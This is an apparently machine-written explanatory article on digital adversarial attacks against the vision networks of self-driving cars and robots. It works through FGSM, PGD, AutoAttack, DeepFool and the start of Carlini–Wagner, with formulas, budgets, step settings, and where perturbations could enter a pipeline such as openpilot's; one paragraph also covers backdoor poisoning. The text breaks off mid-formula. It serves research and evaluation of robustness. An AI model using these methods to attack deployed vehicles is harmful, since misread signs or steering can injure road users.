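# Digital adversarial attacks on the vision models of self-driving vehicles and robots

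## How machines see through cameras, and what a digital attack changes

A digital adversarial attack changes camera data after the scene has been captured, to cause an error in a neural network, a mathematical function that has learned its task from examples. The altered image usually looks ordinary to a person, but the network may label a stop sign as a yield sign or return a steering angle that takes the car out of its lane. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example, and the difference between it and the original the perturbation, written δ.

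The consequences are more serious in vehicles and robots than in photo software, because these machines move according to the network's output. Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri (2025), in *Securing (vision-based) autonomous systems*, a review of 237 papers, describe an industry shifting towards cameras. Their clearest example is Tesla, whose driving systems deliberately leave out radar and lidar, which measures distance with lasers. They point out that a vision model's output feeds into planning and control with little human oversight, so its mistakes usually spread to those later stages. How far a mistake spreads depends on what lies between the camera and the motors.

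### From the lens to the motors

openpilot is a driving assistant that steers, accelerates and brakes an ordinary car while the driver watches the road. It makes a good worked example because comma.ai, the company behind it, publishes the code. Its road camera captures 20 frames a second, according to *comma.ai openpilot Codebase Analysis*. One program sets focus and exposure and writes each frame to memory that other programs on the device can read. A second program picks the frame up and warps it, because owners mount the device at slightly different angles and the network expects a view aligned with the car. Vision systems generally crop and scale the picture at this stage too, since most networks accept only one input size.

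The network receives an image as a list of numbers. In the usual format, each pixel has a value from 0 to 255 for each of red, green and blue, and software often divides these values by 255 so that they lie between 0 and 1. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size in image-recognition research, becomes 150,528 numbers.

The openpilot network uses its input to estimate lane lines, road edges, the cars ahead and the path the car should take. Until recently, a separate optimiser turned that path into a smooth plan. The release described in *openpilot 0.10* removed the optimiser from steering, and from speed control in one of the two driving modes, so the network now does that planning. A control program running 100 times a second converts the plan into a steering angle and an acceleration, then into messages on the CAN bus, the wiring that carries commands between the car's components.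 The steering and brakes respond, and the car's movement changes what the camera captures in the next frame.

Other vehicles split the work into more stages. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) describes a pipeline that synchronises and combines readings from cameras, lidar, radar and ultrasonic sensors. Algorithms then detect objects, classify them, track them from frame to frame and predict their behaviour, and a planner uses the results. A tracker can compensate when a sign goes undetected for a single frame. By contrast, according to *openpilot 0.11*, comma.ai has since 2021 shipped models trained end to end, without reference to lane lines or other hand-coded features.

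An attacker could change the data at any of several insertion points along this path. If a perturbation enters before the warp, the warp stretches and resamples it along with the picture. A perturbation that enters afterwards reaches the network exactly as the attacker computed it. The textbook formulas assume this second case, which is easier for the attacker.

### The network as a function

Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, write a network as a chain of functions:

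$$F(x) = f_n(\theta_n, f_{n-1}(\theta_{n-1}, \dots f_1(\theta_1, x)))$$

Here x is the list of pixel numbers, each f is a layer, and each θ holds that layer's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. If F is a classifier, it outputs a probability for each of its labels.

Training needs a score for how wrong an answer is, and that score is the loss. For classifiers the usual choice depends only on the probability that the network gives to the correct label y:

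$$L(x, y) = -\log F_y(x)$$

When a network assigns a probability of 0.9 to the correct label for a stop sign, its loss is about 0.1. If that probability falls to 0.1, the loss rises to 2.3.

The gradient collects, for every number in the input, how fast the loss would rise if that number rose slightly and the rest stayed as they were:

$$\nabla_x L = \left( \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_1}, \dots, \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_m} \right)$$

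Engineers train a network by computing the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, then adjusting the weights so that the loss falls. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) explain in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* that the early attacks use the same method but keep the weights fixed and change the image instead. To cause an error, the attacker changes the pixels in the direction that makes the loss rise. One backward pass through the network gives this direction for all 150,528 numbers in the image at once, so the attacker doesn't have to guess.

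### How big a change counts as small

Without some limit the problem is trivial, since an attacker could replace the stop sign with a picture of a tree. Researchers therefore cap the size of δ, and they measure size with a norm. Two norms appear throughout the field:

$$\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2} \qquad\qquad \|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|$$

The L2 norm is the overall length of the perturbation and the L∞ norm is its largest single change, so the two can rank the same perturbations in opposite orders. Shifting every one of the picture's 150,528 numbers by 8/255, about 3% of the full range, gives an L∞ norm of 0.03 and an L2 norm of 12.2. Changing only one number, from 0 to 1, gives a value of 1 for both norms, which makes it the far larger change by L∞ but the far smaller one by L2.

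The cap itself is the perturbation budget, written ε. An L∞ budget of 8/255 lets the attacker move every colour value by up to 8 steps out of 255. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, give the problem that most studies then try to solve:

$$\delta_{adv} = \arg\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(x+\delta, y)$$

The attacker looks for the perturbation within the budget that makes the network most wrong. Nobody can solve this problem exactly for a large network, but methods such as FGSM and PGD approximate the solution.

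An attack can instead look for the smallest perturbation that causes an error. In *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field, Biggio and Roli (2017) consider this a good way to study how sensitive a network is, but not how secure it is. An attacker who may change an image by a certain amount will not stop at the first wrong answer, but will use the whole allowance to make the network as confident as possible in its error.

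Norms also measure only roughly how visible a change is. Gilmer and colleagues note that shifting an entire photograph sideways by one pixel is hard to notice, yet for most images it is a large change in any of these norms. They also note that images at the same L2 distance from an original can look very different from one another. Visibility is a slightly odd criterion in a car anyway, since normally no person looks at the frames before they reach the network.

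### Where and when the attacker acts

Wei, Pu and colleagues (2022), in *Visual Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Physical World*, distinguish physical from digital attacks by whether they happen before or after the camera captures the image. A physical attack might put a patch on a stop sign or a transparent film in front of the lens. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) describes an attack of this kind. A digital attack changes the pixels of the captured image or video. The term also covers changes to features, the intermediate numbers that a network computes from the pixels and that some experimental vehicles send to one another.

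A sticker has to keep working across distances, angles and lighting, and through the distortions of the lens and sensor. A digital perturbation doesn't, so it can be faint and cover the whole frame. Wei and colleagues observe that a camera would fail to pick up such a perturbation if someone tried to reproduce it in the street. But a digital attacker needs a way to write to the vehicle's data, which is harder to get than physical access to a sign. Most digital experiments assume the attacker can already write to that data.

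An evasion attack happens after a model is finished and changes only its inputs. A poisoning attack corrupts the model's training, for instance by slipping altered pictures into the training data. Biggio and Roli count backdoors among the poisoning attacks. In a backdoor attack, the attacker tampers with a model so that it behaves normally until a chosen trigger appears, then releases it for others to build into their products. In their example, a network reports a speed limit when a stop sign carries the trigger. The formulas above all concern evasion. Poisoning requires access to a developer's data or model files before the vehicle sets off, but no access to the live video.

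### What the attacker wants and knows

An attacker may want the network to make any error or a particular one. If the aim is for a car to miss a stop sign, it hardly matters whether the network reports a yield sign or a billboard, but making the car speed up may require the exact label "speed limit 80". Most papers call the first attack untargeted and the second targeted. Biggio and Roli prefer "error-generic" and "error-specific", because in security work a targeted attack is one aimed at a particular victim. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues add a milder goal, lowering the network's confidence in the right answer.

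A targeted attack, which forces a chosen error, also succeeds as an untargeted attack, which can force any error, so untargeted attacks can't be harder than targeted ones. Gilmer and colleagues use this to check published results. If a defence appears to work better against untargeted attacks than against targeted ones, the test was probably too weak. For the same reason, an attack success rate, the share of attempts that meet the attacker's goal, means little without knowing that goal.

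Attackers also differ in how much they know about the model. Biggio and Roli list what an attacker might know: the training data, the features the model uses, the learning algorithm and the trained weights. A white-box attacker knows all of this and can compute the gradient directly, which makes white-box results a worst case for the defender. A grey-box attacker knows only some of it, typically the kind of model but not its weights or training data. This attacker usually collects similar data, trains a surrogate model on it, and attacks the surrogate in the hope that the same attack will work on the target. A black-box attacker can at most submit images and see the model's outputs, and in the strictest version cannot do even that.

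Biggio and Roli doubt that any attacker starts with no knowledge of the target model. Someone attacking a traffic-sign recognition model knows that it takes pixels as input and learned from pictures of traffic signs, which is enough to build a surrogate model. Attackers outside the laboratory can sometimes get white-box knowledge too. For example, they can download openpilot's code.

### Two discoveries in 2013

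The gradient-based attack has two independent origins. One is in computer security, where Biggio, Corona and colleagues wanted to know whether a criminal could evade a learned malware detector (*Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, 2013). They altered an input by following the gradient of the classifier's score, staying within a fixed maximum distance of the original. In a small demonstration on images, they attacked a linear classifier trained on 100 handwritten digits to tell a 3 from a 7. It soon classified an altered 3 as a 7, although the image barely resembled a 7.

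In the serious test, on PDF files, adding five to ten keywords to a malicious file was nearly always enough to get it past a linear classifier. An attacker who had only a surrogate classifier trained on 100 files did almost as well. Neural networks at first seemed much harder to evade because their gradient was close to zero over large regions, which left the attack with no direction to follow. Adding a term that pulled the file towards legitimate examples helped the attack make progress again.

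According to Biggio and Roli, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) were trying to understand what networks learn, rather than studying security, in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They looked for the smallest change that would make a network assign an image to another class, and expected to see the background or the shape of the object change. For an image x, they searched for the δ with the smallest L2 norm such that the network gives x + δ a chosen label while every pixel stays between 0 and 1. They could make AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, label unrelated photographs "ostrich". The average distortion over 64 images was 0.0065 on the scale from 0 to 1, which is less than 2 on a scale from 0 to 255.

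The paper also compared these changes with random noise. When noise made handwritten digits hardly readable, the network still classified about half of them correctly. Perturbations about a sixteenth as strong, computed for that network, reduced its accuracy to zero. The direction of the change therefore matters far more than its size. Many of the altered images also fooled other networks, which is why the surrogate is useful.

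Szegedy and colleagues coined the term "adversarial examples" and have received most of the credit for discovering them; *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still names their paper as the first empirical observation. Biggio and Roli object that researchers were already fooling linear spam filters in 2004. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) pointed out that linear classifiers share this weakness with deep networks.

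Driving soon became the standard example of an adversarial attack. In 2015, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues imagined a driverless car that fails to stop because someone has slightly altered a sign. A year later, Papernot, Jha and colleagues printed two photographs of a stop sign that looked identical to the eye, one of which a network classified as a yield sign. They wrote that this could endanger "a car without failsafes", and that attacking a real car would mean altering the sign itself, perhaps with stickers or paint. Their experiment fooled a classifier and involved no vehicle. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), still opens with vehicles swerving into oncoming lanes and stop signs misread as speed limit signs.

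Gilmer and colleagues called the stop sign "perhaps the most common motivating scenario" but found it unconvincing, because knocking the sign over is easier, needs no knowledge of machine learning and works every time, and a car has to cope with missing signs anyway. They were writing about physical signs, but a similar objection applies to digital attacks, since someone able to rewrite a car's video could erase the sign from it. Anyone arguing that small perturbations are worth worrying about has to explain what the attacker gains by keeping them small. On the practical side, they also have to explain how an attacker computes a perturbation that a given network will misread, and how that perturbation could get into a working machine, somewhere between its camera and its motors.

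## Computing a perturbation within a fixed pixel budget: FGSM and PGD

The fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, computes a perturbation from a single gradient. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* introduced it in 2014 with this formula:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x, y))$$

The sign function turns each number in the gradient into +1 if it is positive, −1 if it is negative and 0 if it is zero, so every colour value with a nonzero gradient moves up or down by exactly ε. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of the same kind and recomputes the gradient after each one. FGSM and PGD are both white-box attacks.

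### Why the sign of the gradient gives the best single step

Close to the original picture, a smooth loss behaves almost like a flat slope. If g is the gradient at x, the loss after a small change δ is approximately

$$L(x+\delta, y) \approx L(x, y) + \sum_i g_i \delta_i$$

The attacker wants to make the sum as large as possible while keeping every δᵢ between −ε and ε. Each δᵢ appears in only one term, and the L∞ limit applies to each δᵢ separately, so the attacker can choose them independently. The best choice is +ε if gᵢ is positive and −ε if it is negative. Each term then contributes ε|gᵢ|, and the whole perturbation raises the approximate loss by ε∑|gᵢ|. No other perturbation within the budget raises it more, so FGSM solves the linearised problem exactly. Yan and Yin (2025) derive the formula the same way in *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving*.

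Under an L2 budget, a large change to one value leaves less for the others. The best perturbation is then εg/‖g‖₂, which changes each value in proportion to its component of the gradient. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) lists this version as the "Fast Gradient L2" method.

A simple example shows how much the signs matter. Take a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels and a score that is just a weighted sum of its 150,528 numbers, where every weight is either +0.001 or −0.001. With a budget of 8/255, changing one number moves the score by about 0.00003. If the attacker matches the sign of every change to the sign of its weight, all these tiny shifts add up:

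$$150{,}528 \times 0.001 \times \tfrac{8}{255} \approx 4.7$$

If the attacker picks the signs at random, most of the shifts cancel. The typical size of what remains grows only with the square root of the number of inputs:

$$\sqrt{150{,}528} \times 0.001 \times \tfrac{8}{255} \approx 0.012$$

The two perturbations are equally large by either norm, but the aligned one is √150,528, or about 388, times as effective. Suppose the score is 2.2, which the usual logistic function converts into a 90% probability of "stop sign". The aligned perturbation can lower the score to −2.5 and the probability to about 7%, while the random one leaves the probability at 90%.

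For n inputs whose weights have an average magnitude of m, the aligned shift is εmn, so it grows with the number of inputs even though no input changes by more than ε. With the same weights and budget, the aligned shift for a 32 by 32 pixel image would be only about 0.1.

### The linear explanation and its limits

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* used this arithmetic to argue that adversarial examples exist because deep networks are nearly linear. Earlier accounts had blamed the networks' extreme non-linearity. According to the paper, engineers build networks from nearly linear parts because these are easier to train, but the output of a nearly linear function with many inputs is easy to push across a decision boundary.

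The paper first tested FGSM on a linear classifier that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s. FGSM finds the worst perturbation exactly for such a classifier, and it raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99% with a budget of 0.25 on the scale from 0 to 1. The digits came from MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images. The paper justified this large budget by noting that the digits are almost pure black and white. With the same budget, FGSM fooled a deeper network on 89.4% of the digits. On CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes, a budget of 0.1 gave an error rate of 87.15%.

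In a control experiment, training a network on digits with random noise of the same maximum size hardly protected it, and it still misclassified at least 86% of the FGSM examples. This also fits the arithmetic, because random noise does not tend to align with the weights, so training on it rarely gives the network a difficult case.

Later measurements complicated the linear explanation. Many networks divide the space of possible inputs into regions. The network is exactly linear within each region, and its slope changes at the borders. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) located these borders along straight lines leading away from a picture. If the linear explanation were literally true, a picture and its FGSM version would lie in the same region. They lay in different regions, and lines in the FGSM direction tended to cross more borders than lines in random directions.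 The paper concluded that this falsifies the explanation's basic assumption. That seems slightly too strong, since a line can cross many borders while the slope barely changes at each one. But the result does rule out treating the network as one linear function throughout the pixel budget.

A result in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) is harder to explain with the linear account. Some successful perturbations pointed partly against the gradient at the original picture. If the loss were linear, it would fall in that direction, so the loss surface must curve along the way. The paper also reports that the loss is often close to linear for small budgets, where FGSM finds nearly the same examples as PGD, but not for large ones.

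The argument also assumes that the average weight m doesn't change with the size of the picture. Training could produce smaller weights for larger pictures, so the shift εmn may not grow with picture size. The arithmetic shows how thousands of tiny changes can add up, but it doesn't predict how large the sum will be for a particular network.

### PGD, line by line

Because the loss bends, the best direction at the original picture may not be the best direction a little further on. PGD therefore checks the gradient again after each small step. For an L∞ budget it consists of four lines, of which the last three repeat:

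$$x^{0} = x + u, \qquad u_i \text{ random between } -\varepsilon \text{ and } \varepsilon$$

$$z = x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^{t}, y))$$

$$z' = \min(\max(z,\; x-\varepsilon),\; x+\varepsilon)$$

$$x^{t+1} = \min(\max(z',\; 0),\; 1)$$

The first line picks a random starting point within the budget. The second takes an FGSM step of size α, which is normally smaller than ε. The third is the projection that gives the method its name, and it returns any value more than ε from the original to the edge of its allowed range. The fourth keeps every value between 0 and 1 so the result is still a valid image. The method is called "descent" even though the attacker increases the loss, because increasing the loss is the same as decreasing its negative.

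Suppose the budget is 8 and the step size is 2 on the 0-to-255 scale. A green value of 100 can then move anywhere between 92 and 108. If it starts at 105 and the gradient is positive, the first step takes it to 107. The second takes it to 109, and the projection pulls it back to 108. If changes elsewhere in the picture then make its gradient negative, the next step takes it to 106. The budget would let a red value of 250 move between 242 and 258, but it has to stop at 255, the top of the scale.

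With an L2 budget, if the perturbation's length exceeds ε, the projection multiplies every change by the same factor to bring the length back to ε.

The basic iterative method, from *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016), is an earlier form of the same attack. It repeats small FGSM steps and clips the result, but starts from the original picture instead of a random point. Authors differ on how to use the two names. Yan and Yin distinguish PGD by its projection onto valid pictures, whereas Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, describe a single PGD attack that can start from either point. Anyone comparing published PGD results therefore has to check the starting point as well as the budget.

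The insertion point also affects the settings. In *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026) ran FGSM and PGD on small camera-steered research cars. The cars' software takes the lower half of each frame, resizes it to 224 by 224 pixels and normalises it by subtracting a typical value for each colour and dividing by a typical spread. The attack changes the picture after normalisation. The usual spread is about 0.225, so a change of 8/255 before normalisation becomes about 0.14 in the numbers that enter the network. An attacker who applied 8/255 directly to the normalised numbers would use less than a quarter of the intended budget.

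### Step size, number of steps and restarts

The step size and the number of steps have to suit each other. If the steps are too small, the attack may run out of them before it has used its budget, and if they are too large, it can keep jumping over the best points. With a budget of 8, a pixel value that starts at one edge of its allowed range has to change by 16 to reach the other. Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of size 2 when training their CIFAR-10 network, enough to change a value by 14, and 20 steps of the same size for their hardest test.

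Taking more steps doesn't make up for a badly chosen step size. Croce and Hein found that the loss levels off after a few iterations for all but extremely small step sizes, and those did not give better results. *WITCHcraft* (Chiang, Geiping and colleagues, 2019) describes attacks without restarts as highly sensitive to step size. Its variant of PGD picks the step size at random, and it outperformed ordinary PGD on MNIST and CIFAR-10 without extra computation.

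A restart runs the whole attack again from another random point, and the attack counts as successful if any run causes an error. Researchers report the outcome as robust accuracy, the share of test pictures that the network still classifies correctly after every attempt. Mądry and colleagues gave their MNIST network a budget of 0.3 and made the attack stronger in stages:

| Attack | Steps | Runs from different starts | Accuracy left |
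|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 98.8% |
| FGSM | 1 | 1 | 95.6% |
| PGD | 40 | 1 | 93.2% |
| PGD | 100 | 1 | 91.8% |
| PGD | 40 | 20 | 90.4% |
| PGD | 100 | 20 | 89.3% |

This network had been trained on PGD examples to make it resistant to attack, a defence called adversarial training. FGSM alone cut a normally trained network's accuracy from 99.2% to 6.4%.

It is less clear how many restarts are enough. Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several pictures. The runs ended in many places, but the final losses were similar. They conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would find points with much higher loss. The results in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019) fit this view, since going from five restarts to 20 lowered robust accuracy by only about 0.2 percentage points.

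In *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019), raising the number of steps to 100 barely changed the network's accuracy under attack, from 57.4% to 57.2%, but 100 steps with 1,000 restarts lowered it to 52.9%. The last figure comes from a sample of 1,000 pictures and is uncertain by about three points either way, so chance could explain part of the drop. *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025) found that three random starts also raised PGD's success rate on newer kinds of network, including vision transformers and CLIP, a model that matches pictures to text.

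### Aiming for a particular label

A targeted attack needs only two changes to the formula. The attacker replaces the correct label with the desired one, and steps downhill instead of uphill:

$$z = x^{t} - \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^{t}, y_{\text{target}}))$$

Each step makes the target label more probable. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* targeted the label to which the network gave the lowest probability, because ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, contains many similar classes, and an untargeted attack may only change the label from one breed of dog to another. Targeting the least likely label produces more serious mistakes, such as classifying a dog as an aeroplane.

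Targeted attacks can also help an attacker who would accept any error. Croce and Hein ran one attack nine times per picture, once for each of the nine most likely wrong labels. In 35 of 36 comparisons on colour photographs, this lowered robust accuracy further than the untargeted version with five restarts did. Forcing a chosen error is still harder than causing any error, but the nine targeted runs together found errors that the untargeted runs had missed.

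### Why one step can fail where many succeed

Suppose the loss rises as one colour value is increased by up to 3, then falls, and is lower at +8 than at the start. The gradient at the start is positive, so FGSM changes the value by the full budget of +8. PGD with a step size of 2 moves to +2 and then to +4, where the gradient is negative, so it then alternates between +2 and +4, on either side of the peak. FGSM can only move each value to the edge of its allowed range, so it misses any perturbation that works in between.

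*Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) reports that FGSM caused errors on about 63% to 69% of ImageNet pictures for budgets from 2 to 32 out of 255, so making the budget 16 times larger gained very little. An iterative attack that targeted the least likely label caused errors in more than 99% of cases. On the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, with a budget of 8, accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD, and 45.8% under 20 steps.

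A network can even learn to resist FGSM but not PGD. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks on FGSM examples with a large budget, the networks adapted to that narrow set of pictures and showed no resistance to PGD. They also criticise an earlier study that reported 70% accuracy under FGSM with a budget of 0.7, a figure that reflected the weakness of the attack. An attacker who may change every value by more than 0.5 can turn any picture into the same uniform grey, so that no classifier can tell what it showed.

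### Masked gradients

Taking more steps doesn't help if adversarial examples still exist but the gradient no longer leads to them, a problem called gradient masking. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from one leading conference and found that seven relied on gradient masking.

Some defences mask the gradient with an operation that has no usable slope. For example, if a defence rounds every pixel to one of a few levels, a tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero. Athalye and colleagues rounded as normal when computing the network's output, but in the backward pass they treated the rounding step as if it had left the picture unchanged. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong but good enough over many steps. Other defences transform the picture at random, so each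 gradient differs from the last. The attacker can overcome this by averaging the gradient over many random draws. Athalye and colleagues used such methods to break six of the seven defences completely and one partly, without exceeding the budgets in the original papers. Four of them fell to 0% accuracy.

Gradients can also vanish by accident. When a network is extremely confident, the probability of the correct label is so close to 1 that the computer may round the gradient of the usual loss to exactly zero. The sign of zero is zero, so PGD doesn't change the image. Multiplying all of a network's raw scores by 1,000 would leave every classification the same while making the network look much harder to attack. Almost every entry in the gradient of one published CIFAR-10 network was zero until Croce and Hein divided its raw scores by a constant. The same attack then gave a much more accurate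 estimate of the network's robustness.

Athalye and colleagues list several symptoms of masking: one-step attacks do better than iterative ones, attacks without gradients do better than attacks with them, random guessing finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed, a larger budget brings no more success, and an unlimited budget still leaves some pictures correctly classified. The last is a symptom because an attacker with no limit should always succeed. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that a defence with none of these symptoms may still be masking its gradient.

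### What Auto-PGD and AutoAttack automate

A measured robust accuracy is only an upper limit on the network's true robust accuracy, because a better attack might succeed on images where the first one failed. The people who design a defence often also test it, and they choose the attack's step size, number of steps and loss. Croce and Hein built Auto-PGD and AutoAttack to remove those choices.

Auto-PGD sets its own step size, so the user chooses only the number of steps. It starts with a step of 2ε, enough to cross the entire allowed range, and adds momentum, which carries over part of the previous step. At set checkpoints, it tests whether to halve the step size. In a run of 100 steps, the first checkpoints come at steps 22, 41, 57 and 70, and the later ones are closer together. The attack halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the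 loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving and the step size did not change at the last checkpoint. It then continues from the best point found so far, so the search is wide at first and becomes finer as the steps shrink.

Croce and Hein also replaced the loss. Their Difference of Logits Ratio, or DLR, uses the network's raw scores s:

$$\mathrm{DLR} = \frac{s_{\text{wrong}} - s_{\text{correct}}}{s_{\text{first}} - s_{\text{third}}}$$

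The numerator is the highest score of any wrong label minus the score of the correct one. The denominator is the gap between the highest and third-highest of all the scores. For scores of 10, 6 and 2, with the first label correct, the DLR is (6 − 10)/(10 − 2) = −0.5. Multiplying the scores by 1,000 still gives −0.5, so overconfidence doesn't mask the gradient in this way. The formula needs at least three classes, so it doesn't apply to a network that outputs only a steering angle.

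Changing the loss lowered accuracy more than automating the step size did. Across 43 defended networks, the best fixed-step PGD left an average accuracy of 54.84% with the usual loss and 50.47% with DLR. Auto-PGD lowered these averages to 54.00% and 48.53%.

AutoAttack runs four attacks on each picture and counts the picture as fooled if any of them succeeds. Two are versions of Auto-PGD, one with the usual loss and one with a targeted form of DLR. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that causes an error. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients, and instead tries random changes and keeps those that help. Three of the CIFAR-10 networks that Croce and Hein tested, all with a budget of about 8/255, show why one attack isn't enough:

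| Accuracy left by | Network A | Network B | Network C |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 81.3% | 79.3% | 93.5% |
| The designers' own test | 43.2% | 52.4% | 31.4% |
| Auto-PGD, usual loss | 79.7% | 40.0% | 89.5% |
| Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | 41.2% | 32.3% | 0.0% |
| FAB | 40.7% | 79.3% | 0.0% |
| Square Attack | 48.0% | 20.4% | 35.8% |
| AutoAttack (all four) | 40.2% | 18.5% | 0.0% |

Network C would have seemed almost immune in a test that used only the usual loss, but the targeted version fooled it on every image. On network B, the gradient-free attack did best, which is one symptom of gradient masking.

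Croce and Hein tested 49 networks of this kind, all without random components. For all but one, they found a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported. The difference exceeded ten percentage points for 13 networks and 30 points for eight. For the exception, the two figures differed by 0.03 points, and the original evaluation had used 180 restarts of 200 steps each.

AutoAttack has become a standard test. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) attributes its popularity to its fixed settings, automatic convergence checks and variety of attacks. Croce and Hein called it a minimum test, and a recent defence needed a tougher one. Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, added a component to existing networks that compares a picture's features with typical features of each class. An early version seemed robust only because an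 abrupt switch between labels masked the gradient. Wang redesigned it and attacked smoother stand-ins for the final version, as well as the original classifier it was built on. In this test, the component raised the robust accuracy of one leading CIFAR-10 network from 74.1% to 76.4%, but lowered its accuracy on unaltered pictures from 93.7% to 91.9%.

### Robust accuracy today

The main public ranking of defended image classifiers, RobustBench, uses AutoAttack. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, reports its best results in July 2026:

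| Test pictures | L∞ budget | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% |

Networks have become considerably more robust since the first PGD results. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues is 44.04% accurate under AutoAttack, about 31 points below the current best. On ImageNet, the only network that Croce and Hein tested with a budget of 4/255 in 2020 was 27.6% accurate. But the newest model on the ranking dates from 2024, and even the best CIFAR-10 model misclassifies about a quarter of the pictures under attack. These networks all had training designed specifically to resist such attacks, which the research cars of Nguyen and colleagues lacked.

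## Finding the smallest perturbation that works: the Carlini–Wagner attack

FGSM and PGD start with a budget and look for the most harmful perturbation within it. The Carlini–Wagner attack starts with a goal, such as making a network classify a stop sign as a yield sign, and looks for the smallest perturbation that achieves it. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, begin from this problem:

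$$\min_\delta \|\delta\| \quad \text{such that} \quad C(x+\delta) = t, \qquad 0 \le x+\delta \le 1$$

Here C is the label the network gives an image, and t is the label the attacker wants. Such attacks are minimum-norm attacks, whereas PGD is a fixed-budget attack.

Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018), in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, describe the minimum-norm problem as the harder of the two. When a perturbation exceeds the budget, PGD projects it back. No similarly simple step moves an image to the nearest point with a chosen label, because finding that point is the minimum-norm problem itself.

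### The linear case and DeepFool

For a linear classifier the answer is a short formula. Take a classifier with two inputs and weights of 3 and 1, whose score must rise by 2 before the label changes. Any perturbation with 3δ₁ + δ₂ = 2 is just enough, and the smallest one depends on the norm:

| Smallest by | Perturbation | L2 norm | L∞ norm | Inputs changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | (0.6, 0.2) | 0.63 | 0.6 | 2 |
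| L∞ | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.71 | 0.5 | 2 |
| L0 | (0.67, 0) | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1 |

The L0 norm counts how many inputs change, whatever the size of each change. For weights w and a margin m to overcome, the L2 and L∞ solutions are

$$\delta = \frac{m}{\|w\|_2^2}\, w \qquad\qquad \delta = \frac{m}{\sum_i |w_i|}\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$$

These point in the same directions as the one-step L2 and L∞ perturbations, but are only as large as they need to be.

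*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) applies these formulas to nonlinear networks. The attack treats the network as linear around the current picture, estimates the distance to the boundary of every other label, and steps to the nearest boundary. It then recomputes the gradients and repeats until the label changes, which usually took fewer than three rounds. Because the search can end exactly on the boundary, the attack enlarges the final perturbation by 2%.

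On GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, DeepFool's perturbations averaged 0.19% of the image's L2 norm, compared with 4.7% for FGSM. This comparison favours DeepFool because FGSM isn't designed to keep the L2 norm small. Measured by the L∞ norm, DeepFool's perturbations were about a third as large as FGSM's on one CIFAR-10 network.

DeepFool doesn't target a particular label, and it isn't guaranteed to find the smallest perturbation. It can also make a defended network look much safer than it is. Rony and colleagues tested it on an adversarially trained MNIST network from Mądry and colleagues. With perturbations limited to an L2 norm of 1.5, the network was 93.1% accurate against DeepFool, but only 67.3% accurate when they took the best result from three attacks for each picture.

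### Turning the label into a margin

Gradient methods can't use the condition C(x+δ) = t directly, because a label either matches or doesn't, with no slope in between. Szegedy and colleagues had replaced it with a penalty based on the usual classification loss. Carlini and Wagner kept the idea of a penalty but changed the function:

$$\min_\delta \; \|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot f(x+\delta)$$

$$f(x') = \max\left(\max_{i \ne t} Z_i(x') - Z_t(x'),\; -\kappa\right)$$

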